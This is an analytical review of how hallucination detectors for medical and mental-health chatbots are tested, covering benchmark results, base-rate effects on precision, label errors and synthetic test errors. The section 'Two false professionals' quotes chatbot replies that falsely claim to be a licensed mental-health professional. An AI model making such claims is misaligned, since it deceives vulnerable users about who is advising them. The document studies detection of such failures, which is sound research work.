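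The test set had 260 items. The 131 hallucinated ones came from prompts that had already caused GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to hallucinate, and the 129 sound ones were near-ideal, physician-vetted answers from HealthBench. The detector reached 81.9% accuracy, with a recall of 83.2%, a precision of 79.8% and an F1 of 0.815. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about one in five of the sound answers, which is a high rate for answers of that quality.

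The test items were probably easier to classify than answers in ordinary use. The hallucinated and sound answers came from different collections, so they may have differed in style and subject as well as truth. A physician had also removed ambiguous prompts from one group and remaining errors from the other. The test lacks the kind of wrong answer a current chatbot is most likely to give, which is mostly correct but contains an error such as a wrong dose. A harder and more useful test would collect many answers to the same questions from the same model and measure how well the detector identifies those that contain an error.

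Test data may also have leaked into the checkers' instructions, which each included ten hallucinated samples as examples. If these samples came from the 131 test items, the detector was tested on some answers it had already been given.

The results depended heavily on the underlying model. Pan and colleagues also tested a version built on Claude and measured how well each version agreed with the physicians' labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The version built on OpenAI's models scored 0.638 and the Claude version 0.369. On an evenly split test set, a kappa of 0.369 corresponds to an accuracy of about 68%. The seven-part design therefore doesn't guarantee good results, and a hospital that switched to another company's model would have to retest the detector.

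### Citations that don't support the claim

Asking a chatbot for sources gives a checker specific texts to read. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and computer code. The 250 medical questions are based on guidelines published before 2023. The tested models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a language model playing the user then asked two follow-up questions.

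The checker extracted claims with their citations and searched the web in up to five rounds. It opened the full text of sources, including PDFs, and picked out the passages most relevant to each claim. It then judged whether the cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either test counted as hallucinated. In one example, a model cited a real paper about the SimpleQA questions and described some of them as time-sensitive, although the paper's criteria exclude questions whose answers change over time.

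The table shows the share of checked claims about medical guidelines that failed.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 72.7% | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.9% | not tested |

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures apply to early 2026. The checker rejected a claim if the source supported only part of it, so the figures don't mean that 29% or 86% of the medical statements were false. A correct statement about a drug would fail if the model attributed it to the wrong guideline, which is easy to do from memory. The questions were also deliberately hard. The results are best read as a warning about citations in detailed answers, and are much weaker evidence about everyday health advice.

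Web search eliminated most of the invented sources but less of the invented content. When GPT-5.2 with reasoning answered research questions, search cut the share of claims attributed to a wrong or non-existent source from 28.1% to 6.4%, and the share whose content the source didn't support from 73.8% to 51.6%. Checking that links work takes little effort and is worth doing, but it would miss most of these errors.

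The checker is imperfect. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims, and agreed on 92.5% of the verdicts about content. The checker matched their consensus on 87.9%, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, which reads search snippets instead of full documents, so reading the full source seems to help. But all the claims came from ten answers to research questions, and nobody made the same comparison for medical claims.

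On medical guidelines, as on legal and research questions, models hallucinated more in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and found that models repeated some wrong references. This can only be part of the explanation, because on research questions GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated just 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. Follow-up questions may also ask for finer details, which models know less about. On coding tasks, the hallucination rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the questions narrowed to fixing particular pieces of code.

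*MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 medical conversations that average 22 rounds. Some discuss several patients and end with a question like "How should he be treated?", so the model has to work out who "he" is. The best of 17 models, GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, passed 59.75% of the cases. The benchmark measures memory and instruction-following rather than hallucination, and its selection process kept questions that several models had failed, which lowers the scores. But a chatbot that confuses two patients can give one of them advice meant for the other, and each sentence of that advice may be true in general.

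In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human graders 41% of the time when it graded the answers unaided, and 92% of the time when it had a list of specific points to check for each conversation. A model judge can therefore agree closely with human graders once someone has worked out what to check, but no such list exists for a live conversation.

### The harm from what is missing

A checker also needs a list of that kind to find omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), since updated with newer models, provides one for each of 100 cases based on questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each case also has ten variants, for a total of 1,100 cases. Three physicians rated every plausible action for a case, 4,249 in all, on how appropriate it was and how much harm could result from taking it or leaving it out. An error counted as severe only if all three rated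 it severe.

One study tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the recommendations directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, and even a perfect detector of false statements would not catch them.

A claim checker might not catch all of the rest either, because harmful advice doesn't have to contain a false statement. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead cautiously, with drugs to dampen the reaction and a slower infusion. A claim checker might find each of Gemini's precautions real and sensible, and so pass a plan that puts her at risk.

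There are good reasons not to treat the 80% as a general figure. The grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it but didn't state it. Many of the omissions, though not necessarily the severe ones, concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. The measure also assumes that a doctor follows the advice without adding to it. The cases came from doctors who had already decided what to ask a specialist, whereas a patient may describe the problem badly but may also need a simpler answer. Even with their omissions, all the models scored better than giving no recommendations at all.

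*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues that put 222 patient questions to four chatbots. The study found 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the model. Those models are now old, and the unsafe answers include problems other than omissions.

Omissions can also cluster in particular subjects. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from missing information on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while Llama 4 scored 2.0 and the other four models scored 0.2 or less. In several other scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored 0. An average across subjects would hide this clustering, and a hallucination detector would have nothing to flag if the remaining sentences were true.

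Automatic grading of omissions can work well when there is a list of what the advice should include. The grader in *First, do NOHARM* agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78). Without a list, a second model can review the advice and add what appears to be missing. In the same paper, this improved the results when a strong model did the final review, and review by a different model beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points, but some combinations of models made the advice worse.

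Human review also has limits. In a randomised part of the study, 101 doctors wrote better plans with GPT-5.4's help than with conventional resources, but they often left out good recommendations it had given them. Noticing that a draft is missing a test is harder than deleting a wrong sentence, because the doctor has to think through the case again.

### A small clinical literature

Most writing about medical hallucinations doesn't measure them. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, searched four databases for work published up to July 2026. They found 2,051 records and kept 21 sources, of which only five were empirical or model-evaluation studies. The rest were reviews, conceptual papers and opinion pieces. One of the five studies was about models that interpret medical images, and another was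 about study support for students. The other three compared models or tried to reduce their errors, and none of the three was designed mainly to test a detector.

The review undercounts the evidence somewhat, because its five studies don't include VeriFact or NOHARM, which are both relevant. A wider search would be unlikely to change the proportions completely, though. The studies it found also used small samples, such as 150 urology questions.

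*Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of language models in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment. Only two counted hallucinations, and none tested a model prospectively in clinical use. One of the two had models extract cognitive test results from patients' notes, and found 3 hallucinations from GPT-4 and 27 from Llama 2. This comparison favours GPT-4, because the reference answers were its own output after human correction.

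In the other study, ChatGPT replied to 60 Reddit posts by people caring for someone with dementia. Three clinicians rated the replies and found no fabrications, but a sample of 60 can't rule out a low rate. If 2% of all such replies contained a fabrication, a sample this size would still have none about 30% of the time. The replies scored 93% for factual accuracy but only 63% for comprehensiveness, so a carer would more often have missed something than read something false.

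## How well does detection work on mental-health conversations?

Researchers have tested detectors on patient records and medical questions far more often than on counselling. In April 2026, BN, Sherrill and colleagues wrote in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* that no hallucination benchmark specifically targeted therapeutic dialogue, where a chatbot might invent a technique or tell a trauma survivor that their condition usually clears up within two weeks. Hussain and colleagues published the most direct test so far that same month. They report that standard detectors miss most hallucinations in counselling replies, and that their own method reaches an F1 of 0.717. Their evidence that standard detectors miss hallucinations is convincing, but their own method's F1 score is less meaningful than it appears.

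### The replies and their labels

Hussain and colleagues gathered chatbot replies to mental-health prompts and had three people from different groups label each one. The groups included clinicians, administrators with mental-health expertise, patients and carers. If the three did not all agree, a senior expert decided the label. Of 4,418 replies, 87 contained a hallucination, just under 2%. The team labelled 3,368 replies for omissions and found 124.

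The study also used a public collection of 994 exchanges, in which 243 replies (24%) were labelled as hallucinated, twelve times the rate in the study's own data. The chatbots may have differed that much in quality, but the labelling standards probably differed too.

Requiring everyone in such a mixed group to agree is a careful way to label replies, but it leaves only 87 hallucinated ones in the new data. Every result on that data depends on those 87, so a handful of replies can noticeably change a score.

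### What standard detectors missed

Hussain and colleagues ran SelfCheckGPT and SAC3, which compare repeated or reworded answers, and RefChecker, which checks claims against a reference. They also used several language models as judges, each scoring replies from 1 (no hallucination) to 10. The threshold that gave the best F1 was 2, the lowest they tried.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Hallucinated share of its test replies |
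|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 17.2% | 57.6% | 0.27 | 50% |
| SAC3 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10% |
| RefChecker | 35.4% | 22.7% | 0.28 | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 9.3% | 100% | 0.17 | 50% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 15.4% | 14.6% | 0.15 | 3.7% |
| o3 as judge | 7.6% | 10.7% | 0.09 | 3.7% |
| Text statistics and a classifier | 64.4% | 69.1% | 0.66 | about 50% |
| Scored features and a classifier | 67.3% | 76.7% | 0.72 | about 50% |

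The last column follows from the accuracy that the paper gives for each detector:

share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall/precision − 2 × recall)

For GPT-4o-mini, which had an accuracy of 54.6%, the formula gives the share of hallucinated test replies as 0.454 / (1 + 0.093 − 0.186), or 50%. The formula doesn't work for SAC3, because its precision is zero. But SAC3 classified every reply as sound and was right 90% of the time, so 10% of its test replies must have been hallucinated.

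The paper's appendix describes a balanced set of 174 replies, presumably 87 hallucinated and 87 sound, which fits the rows at 50%. GPT-5 and o3 must have been tested on a very different mix, because a judge with a recall of 15% could not reach GPT-5's accuracy of 93.6% on a balanced set. So the precision and F1 figures are not all comparable.

Correcting for this raises GPT-5's score, but it remains low. GPT-5's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.4% of sound replies. On a balanced set, it would have a precision of about 82% and an F1 of about 0.26. Hussain and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on a balanced set of 486 replies from the public collection, where it scored 0.23. With eight labelled examples in its prompt, it scored 0.52, and the score was still rising with each added pair of examples. So GPT-5 was a poor judge without guidance, but more examples might improve it further.

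SelfCheckGPT caught 17% of the hallucinated replies and wrongly flagged about 13% of the sound ones, which is barely better than flagging at random. Its main problem was missed hallucinations, not the false alarms one might expect from a consistency check when there are many good ways to comfort someone. GPT-4o-mini flagged only about eight replies, all correctly.

### Scoring features and weighing them

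Hussain and colleagues argue that "is this a hallucination?" is too vague a question for a language model, and that narrower questions get better answers. Their method has a model score each reply in five areas:

1. Logical consistency. The model extracts factual statements and looks for pairs that contradict each other.
2. Entities and relationships. It lists the named drugs, people and organisations, and rates how likely each is to be an invention.
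3. Factual accuracy. It pulls out checkable claims and rates them against medical and psychological knowledge.
4. Uncertainty. It rates hedging, expressions of certainty and vague wording.
5. Professional tone. It rates relevance, empathy, style and whether the reply suits a therapeutic setting.

The researchers feed these scores, along with the judge's overall scores for hallucination and omission, into an ordinary classifier, which learns from the labelled replies how much weight to give each score. They tried eight kinds of classifier and tested each on replies it had not learned from.

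On the balanced set, the F1 of 0.717 corresponds to catching about 59 of the 87 hallucinated replies and wrongly flagging about 18 of the 87 sound ones. A much simpler classifier, which used 29 text statistics such as reply length, punctuation and hedging words instead of a language model, caught about 56 and wrongly flagged 25. Using the language model therefore caught about three more hallucinated replies and avoided about seven false alarms. Even the lower false-alarm rate, about 20%, would be a heavy burden where 2% of replies contain a hallucination.

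A difference of ten replies could easily be luck. The researchers split the data into five parts and tested on each in turn, so each test had only about 35 replies. The best combination in their detailed results scored 0.707, with a standard deviation of 0.132 across the five parts. Elsewhere in the paper, this variation is given as below 0.02, but it is higher for most combinations in the paper's tables. The researchers also tried six scoring models and eight classifiers, and the best of so many combinations will look somewhat better than it is.

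F1 is also an odd measure to use on a balanced set. A detector that flagged all 174 replies would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.667, slightly higher than the F1 of the text statistics. F1 heavily penalizes a judge that flags few replies, like GPT-4o-mini, but barely penalizes one that flags too many. AUROC is fairer here, and Hussain and colleagues report both measures for several methods.

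| Method | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with a plain prompt | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Judge with an automatically tuned prompt | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Scored features and a classifier (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| One probability from Llama 3.3 70B, text length and a classifier | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Scores from three models and a classifier | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The features score far higher than the tuned prompt on F1, and the paper concludes that prompting alone cannot match them, but the two are almost level on AUROC. A classifier that combined the reply's length with a single probability, obtained by asking one open model, did at least as well as the five-part analysis.

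F1 and AUROC also rank individual features differently. The paper rates the score for invented entities above the judge's overall hallucination score because its F1 is higher, at 0.581 against 0.484. But its AUROC is 0.519, close to chance, while the judge's score reaches 0.644, the highest the paper lists for any single feature on this task. The judge seems to rank replies tolerably well but cluster its scores at the bottom of the scale. A classifier trained on labelled replies can learn where to set the cutoff.

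The result is still useful in practice, because a company with a few hundred labelled replies could build a better detector than an off-the-shelf judge, using an open model on its own machines. It is much weaker evidence that the clinical features are responsible for the improvement. Removing the omission score hurt hallucination detection more than removing any other feature (AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.585), which suggests that the classifier is partly detecting bad replies in general.

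The method did better on the public collection, with an F1 of 0.849 and an AUROC of 0.913. This collection has nearly three times as many hallucinated replies to learn from. But the researchers trained and tested it within each collection, so the result doesn't show that a detector trained on one chatbot's replies would work on another's.

### Two false professionals

The method's successes include the reply about transcranial magnetic stimulation that opens "As a licensed mental health professional". The judge gave it a 2 out of 10 and called it mostly accurate. That score equals the best threshold, so whether the judge flagged the reply depends on whether a score at the threshold counts as a flag. The trained classifier gave the reply a 79% probability of containing a hallucination, compared with 100% for the reply in which the model claimed to have "worked with many individuals".

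Another user wrote about existential distress, and the chatbot suggested talking to a trusted friend, a relative or a "mental health professional (like me)". The words "like me" make the same false claim to be a professional, but the classifier gave it a probability of 0.05%, which is too low for any sensible threshold to catch.

The researchers say that the classifier caught the first reply because the reply combined heavy hedging with expressions of certainty, and missed the other because the sensitive subject had increased the hedging and the judge's score was low. Hedging therefore seems to count towards a flag in one reply and against it in the other. A classifier can learn such combinations, but neither explanation mentions the claim to be a professional, so the classifier was apparently responding to how the replies sounded.

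The instructions for the five areas don't directly cover whether the chatbot claims to be a person or to hold a qualification. The version that combines scores from three models does include "therapist impersonation", but its F1 was only slightly higher, at 0.729. A simple search for phrases like "as a licensed" and "like me" might be a useful addition for catching these claims, though a chatbot can imply a career in many other ways.

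### Whose verdict counts as correct?

Hussain and colleagues also measured how well people did at detection. They recruited 233 participants and excluded everyone whose F1 against the final labels was below 0.2, which left 55.

| Group | People kept | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 15 | 0.667 |
| Patients | 17 | 0.623 |
| Care partners | 4 | 0.556 |
| Licensed mental-health providers | 9 | 0.426 |
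| Mental-health researchers | 9 | 0.406 |

(The 55 also included one administrator.) The average over the five groups is 0.536, and the paper describes its detector as comparable to an individual annotator. That comparison is unfair in both directions. Discarding three quarters of the people for low scores raises the human average. But some of them scored zero only because their sample contained no hallucinated replies, so the samples were almost certainly not balanced, and F1 is lower when hallucinations are rare. A person who catches 60% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 1% of sound replies would have an F1 of about 0.57 at the natural rate of 2%, but about 0.75 on the detector's balanced set.

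The low scores for clinicians are more troubling. The researchers suggest that living with a mental-health problem gives patients a valuable perspective, which may be true, but it doesn't explain why the general public did best. Chance may explain it, because the scores are very coarse. If a person's sample contains a single hallucinated reply, catching it and raising one false alarm gives an F1 of exactly 0.667. Clinicians may also have applied a stricter standard. Suppose a reply misdescribes how a therapy works, and only the clinician among the three labellers notices. The senior expert then decides the label, and if that expert lets the reply pass, a clinician who correctly flags it later is marked wrong.

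F1 scores alone can't settle this, but other studies have measured how far experts agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and was 0.204 for factual correctness. Anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on ADHD.

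Much of the disagreement came from psychiatrists applying different standards. One gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, so she or he gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They would presumably agree about a chatbot that claims to have a licence, but not about one that just doesn't mention it is an AI.

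The correlations may exaggerate the problem, because they fall when all the replies are of similar quality. Raters typically differed by about half a point. In *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), five professionals rated each answer to a set of counselling questions, and their agreement on factual consistency was good (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But the answers included some by human therapists on a public forum, which the raters scored well below the models' answers, and larger differences in quality make it easier for raters to agree.

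More raters can also help. In simulated Japanese counselling, *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports that a single expert's reliability was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four measures and 0.03 on a fifth. Averaging the ratings of eight to ten experts raised reliability on the first four to about 0.8. Jafari and colleagues would object that such an average may match no actual clinician's view. This hardly matters for a plain fabrication like "Anxiolyze-500", but it matters a good deal when one clinician would call a reply false reassurance and another would call it kindness.

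### Where other studies agree, and where they don't

CounselBench supports the claim that model judges are too lenient. Li and colleagues recruited 100 mental-health professionals, who produced 2,000 evaluations of answers to 100 real questions and marked the sentences they objected to. Nine model judges then did the same task. Most of the judges caught none of the incorrect or toxic sentences that at least two professionals had flagged. The judges also often gave perfect or nearly perfect scores for factual consistency, but this is weaker evidence because the professionals' averages for the three models being evaluated were also high, between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 4.

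In another part of the study, clinicians wrote 120 questions designed to provoke specific failures, such as recommending a drug or speculating about symptoms, and nine models answered them. The best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 of 0.50 at detecting these failures. The professionals found the failure in about 26% of the answers, so a judge that flagged every answer would have scored about 0.42. The judges did little better than that, even with definitions and examples to work from. However, most of these failures are not hallucinations, and the judges are no longer current models.

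*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four strong judges with human experts across 70,000 ratings and also found that the judges systematically inflated their scores. They were reliable on how informative a reply was, but less reliable on safety and relevance. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the counsellor replies that experts called harmful, but its chance-corrected agreement with the experts was only fair (a kappa of 0.33 to 0.39). Most of the 100 test dialogues were apparently harmful, so a judge that labelled nearly everything harmful would also have had high recall.

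The clearest counterexample to Hussain and colleagues' results is *TEA-Bench* by Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), which tests emotional-support chatbots that can look up information such as maps, weather and news. A prompted language model checks whether each place, time, event or outside condition in a reply comes from the user or from a lookup. On 150 replies with human labels, the model had a precision of 0.895 and an F1 of 0.823, which implies a recall of about 0.76. This is far better than any judge did on Hussain and colleagues' data.

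Sui and colleagues gave their judge an easier task. It checks replies for faithfulness errors against the conversation and the lookups, and ignores general emotional support. The human labellers followed the same instructions as the model, so their agreement with it shows that the model can apply the rule, but not that the rule finds the falsehoods that matter. For example, a correct crisis-line number that the chatbot learned in training could count as a hallucination because it wasn't in the conversation. Under this rule, between 9% and 61% of the replies contained a hallucination when the chatbots had no lookups, compared with 2% in Hussain and colleagues' collection.

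Concrete questions also seem to help when rating safety. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and model judges rate 90 simulated conversations with users at varying risk of suicide, using a 30-item form about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. The clinicians agreed well with one another (an alpha of 0.77), and a model judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and had trained on the form together, which probably raised their agreement. The form measures unsafe behaviour rather than hallucination, so a chatbot could pass every item and still mention a drug that doesn't exist.

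Hussain and colleagues' method was worse at detecting omissions than hallucinations. On a balanced set of 248 replies, its F1 was 0.637, lower than flagging every reply would score, and its AUROC was about 0.66. GPT-5, used simply as a judge, had an F1 of 0.678 on the same set, and 0.700 when given two examples, so the method's features gave no advantage on this task.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness in judges of clinical notes that software had drafted from recorded visits. They paired flawed notes with clean copies and measured how often a judge scored the flawed one lower. Eight judge designs did so 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time for omissions, where chance is 50%. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote didn't help much. Detection recovered when a model first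 listed the facts established in the visit and then looked for each one in the note. For a reply to someone who mentions self-harm, that list would look a lot like the form Bentley and colleagues used.

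## What do test scores say about live use?

A detector's test score can be accurate and still poorly predict how the detector would perform on a live service. Hallucinations are usually far more common in test samples than in ordinary replies. That difference alone can make nearly all of a detector's flags wrong in live use, even if most were right in testing.

### From a balanced sample to 10,000 replies

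On a balanced sample of counselling replies, the detector built by Hussain and colleagues had a precision of 0.767 and a recall of 0.673. When a sample holds equal numbers of hallucinated and sound replies, these two figures fix the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.673 × 0.233 / 0.767 ≈ 0.204

In the full collection, only 1.97% of replies contained a hallucination. If a chatbot with that base rate sends 10,000 replies and the detector checks them all, the expected result is:

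| | Reply contains a hallucination | Reply is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 133 | 2,004 | 2,137 |
| Detector passes it | 64 | 7,799 | 7,863 |
| Total | 197 | 9,803 | 10,000 |

About 6% of the flags are correct. Raising that to 50% at the same recall would require limiting false alarms to 133, which means cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to about 1.35%.

The same calculation is easier to reuse in terms of odds:

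odds that a flag is right = base rate / (1 − base rate) × recall / false-alarm rate

This detector's recall is about 3.3 times its false-alarm rate, so a flag multiplies the odds of a hallucination by about 3.3, whatever the base rate.

| Base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% (the balanced sample) | 77% |
| 24% (the public collection in the same study) | 52% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 1.97% | 6% |
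| 1% | 3% |

The last row implies that if a company halves its chatbot's hallucination rate, each of the detector's flags becomes about half as likely to be correct, even though the detector hasn't changed.

People tend to overlook base rates when they judge probabilities. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces this "base-rate fallacy" to Bar-Hillel's 1980 work. It also cites Saito and Rehmsmeier, who showed in 2015 that AUROC and related measures, unlike precision, do not depend on the base rate.

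This assumes that the test's recall and false-alarm rate carry over to live replies. The false-alarm rate apparently comes from only 87 sound replies, so given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 30%. Across that range, if recall stays the same, between 4% and 9% of flags would be right.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) does this conversion for tools that check whether the references in scientific papers are real. In its main test set, 54% of the references were fabricated or wrong, but it estimates the rate in real submissions at roughly 2%.

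| Model | F1 in the test | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags that are right at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.89 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.73 | 91% | 70% | 3% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 had a better F1 than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a conference using DeepSeek would have to check about 39 flags to find one bad reference, compared with six for Gemini. The order of the models in the last column hardly depends on the 2% base rate, because it enters the odds formula in the same way for every model.

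Much lower false-alarm rates may be possible when the task is narrow. In the same study, a rule-based tool settled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model that could search databases. Together they caught 99% of the bad references with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. If 2% of references were bad, roughly a third of the flags would be right. The researchers developed the rule-based tool alongside the test, and they treat this result as an upper bound. References are also much easier to look up than advice.

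### When the labels are wrong

These calculations depend on the test labels being correct. Labelling thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many researchers use a program instead, often ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap and was originally meant for grading summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. The score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words that are in this sequence and the fraction of the reference's words that are. Researchers often label an answer as hallucinated if its score is below 0.3.

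Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". The shared sequence is one word, which is all of the reference but only a sixth of the answer. The score is 2 × 1 × (1/6) / (1 + 1/6), or about 0.29, so the correct answer is labelled "hallucinated". A wrong answer can also count as sound. The correct target for the cancer drug sotorasib is "KRAS G12C". The wrong answer "KRAS G12D" shares one of its two words with the reference, so it scores 0.5 and passes.

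*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much such labels distort detector scores. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three public collections. The answers were labelled once with ROUGE-L and once by GPT-4o mini, and six detectors were scored against both sets of labels. In the worst case, switching from ROUGE-L to GPT-4o mini labels lowered the AUROC of perplexity (a measure based on token probabilities) from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to one collection. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. The detector lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

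Some detectors were barely affected. Semantic entropy's average score fell from 0.782 to 0.712 with Mistral but rose slightly with Llama, from 0.751 to 0.760.

Much of the inflation seems to come from length. Long answers score low on word overlap whether or not they are right, and some detectors also respond strongly to length, so the detector and the label can agree for a reason unrelated to truth. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers raised the measured AUROC on one collection from 0.852 to 0.964. Length is still somewhat informative, because wrong answers did tend to be longer. With the judge's labels, the average length of several answers scored 0.72 for Llama, not far below semantic entropy at 0.77.

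The researchers also had people label 200 answers, and these labels matched the judge's much better than ROUGE-L's. They chose the sample to include many cases where the two methods disagreed, so it probably makes ROUGE-L look worse than a random sample would. Still, people rated about a quarter of the answers the judge called hallucinated as correct.

Labels supplied by a model create a different problem when the detector is also a model. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) collected answers that three models had written from supplied passages. Up to six people labelled each answer, sentence by sentence. The researchers then scored each detector against both these labels and labels from a language model.

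| Detector | F1 with human labels | F1 with model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with three examples in its prompt | 0.692 | 0.929 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.675 | 0.763 |
| Small model trained as a detector | 0.663 | 0.708 |

The model labels matched the human ones 74.9% of the time, the same accuracy that Chen and colleagues report for their plain judge, so that judge apparently produced the labels. The judge in the first row is the same system with three examples added, so its score of 0.929 mostly measures how well a model agrees with itself. Random label errors lower the score instead. When the researchers flipped 15% of the human labels at random, this judge's F1 fell to 0.613.

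The labelling model's accuracy also depends on its instructions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people label 900 answers from three small models as factually correct or not, then gave the same task to seven model judges. When instructed to judge whether the short reference answer supported the response, GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers as hallucinated, typically because the answers added true details missing from the reference.

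With a different prompt that asked the judge to look for contradictions and false claims, GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels rose from a kappa of 0.02–0.31 to 0.62–0.78, depending on which model had written the answers. Two people agreed with each other at 0.81. Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 0.69 and 0.76 with either prompt, so it seems to have interpreted the original, ambiguous prompt more sensibly. Without human labels, a researcher could not have known which judge to trust.

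Label errors distort a test set more when hallucinations are rare. If people wrongly marked 1% of the 9,803 sound replies in the earlier example as hallucinations, they would add 98 false cases to the 197 real ones. A third of the replies labeled as hallucinations would then be sound.

### Errors written for the test

When only 2% of replies contain a hallucination, collecting a few hundred hallucinations means reading thousands of replies. Many researchers therefore ask a model to write wrong answers on purpose. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) distinguish these synthetic errors from natural ones and from errors that researchers provoke under conditions they set up. They argue that a score depends on both the detector and the test, and that scores from different tests are rarely comparable.

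The scoring rule can change the result. Belikova and Rykov took passages that one annotator had marked as hallucinated and scored them against the majority view of the other annotators. The average F1 was 0.288 when the boundaries had to match exactly, and 0.653 when the score counted shared characters.

Synthetic errors can be much too easy to detect. Chen and colleagues trained the same small model as a detector on several collections. Its F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, where GPT-3.5 had been told to write the wrong answers, but 0.671 and 0.663 on two collections of natural hallucinations. The collections differ in other ways, such as passage length, but style is a likely explanation. When the researchers plotted the texts by similarity, HaluEval's wrong answers were separate from the correct ones, while natural hallucinations were mixed in with correct answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had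 also found that wording alone is almost enough to separate HaluEval's wrong answers from its correct ones.

Some of the labels may also be wrong. A model told to hallucinate may accidentally write something true, and the answers labeled as sound may contain unprompted errors that nobody checked for.

Still, synthetic errors can be useful for training. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors that a model had inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews in which annotators had found 20 hallucinations. One detector caught all 20. That is encouraging, although a detector with a true recall of 86% would catch all 20 about one time in twenty. It also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 252, so only about 7% of its flags were right, which is very close to the result in the mental-health example.

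### New subjects, new models, new languages

A live service keeps changing after testing ends. The company may replace the chatbot's model, and users bring up new subjects, on which probes in particular often lose much of their accuracy.

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used eight models from three families, training detectors on two families and testing them on the third. Established trained detectors, including Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and semantic entropy probes, had average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing. This is probably because different models arrange their activations differently, so weights learned on one model are meaningless on another. Semantic entropy itself, which needs no training, averaged about 0.7.

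Deng and colleagues' own detector uses the relationships between activations across layers and words, rather than their raw values. Its training also includes practice on models held out from the rest. It averaged about 0.8 on the unfamiliar model families, so a detector does not always fail on a new model. But the method needs access to activations, and none of the seven test collections was medical.

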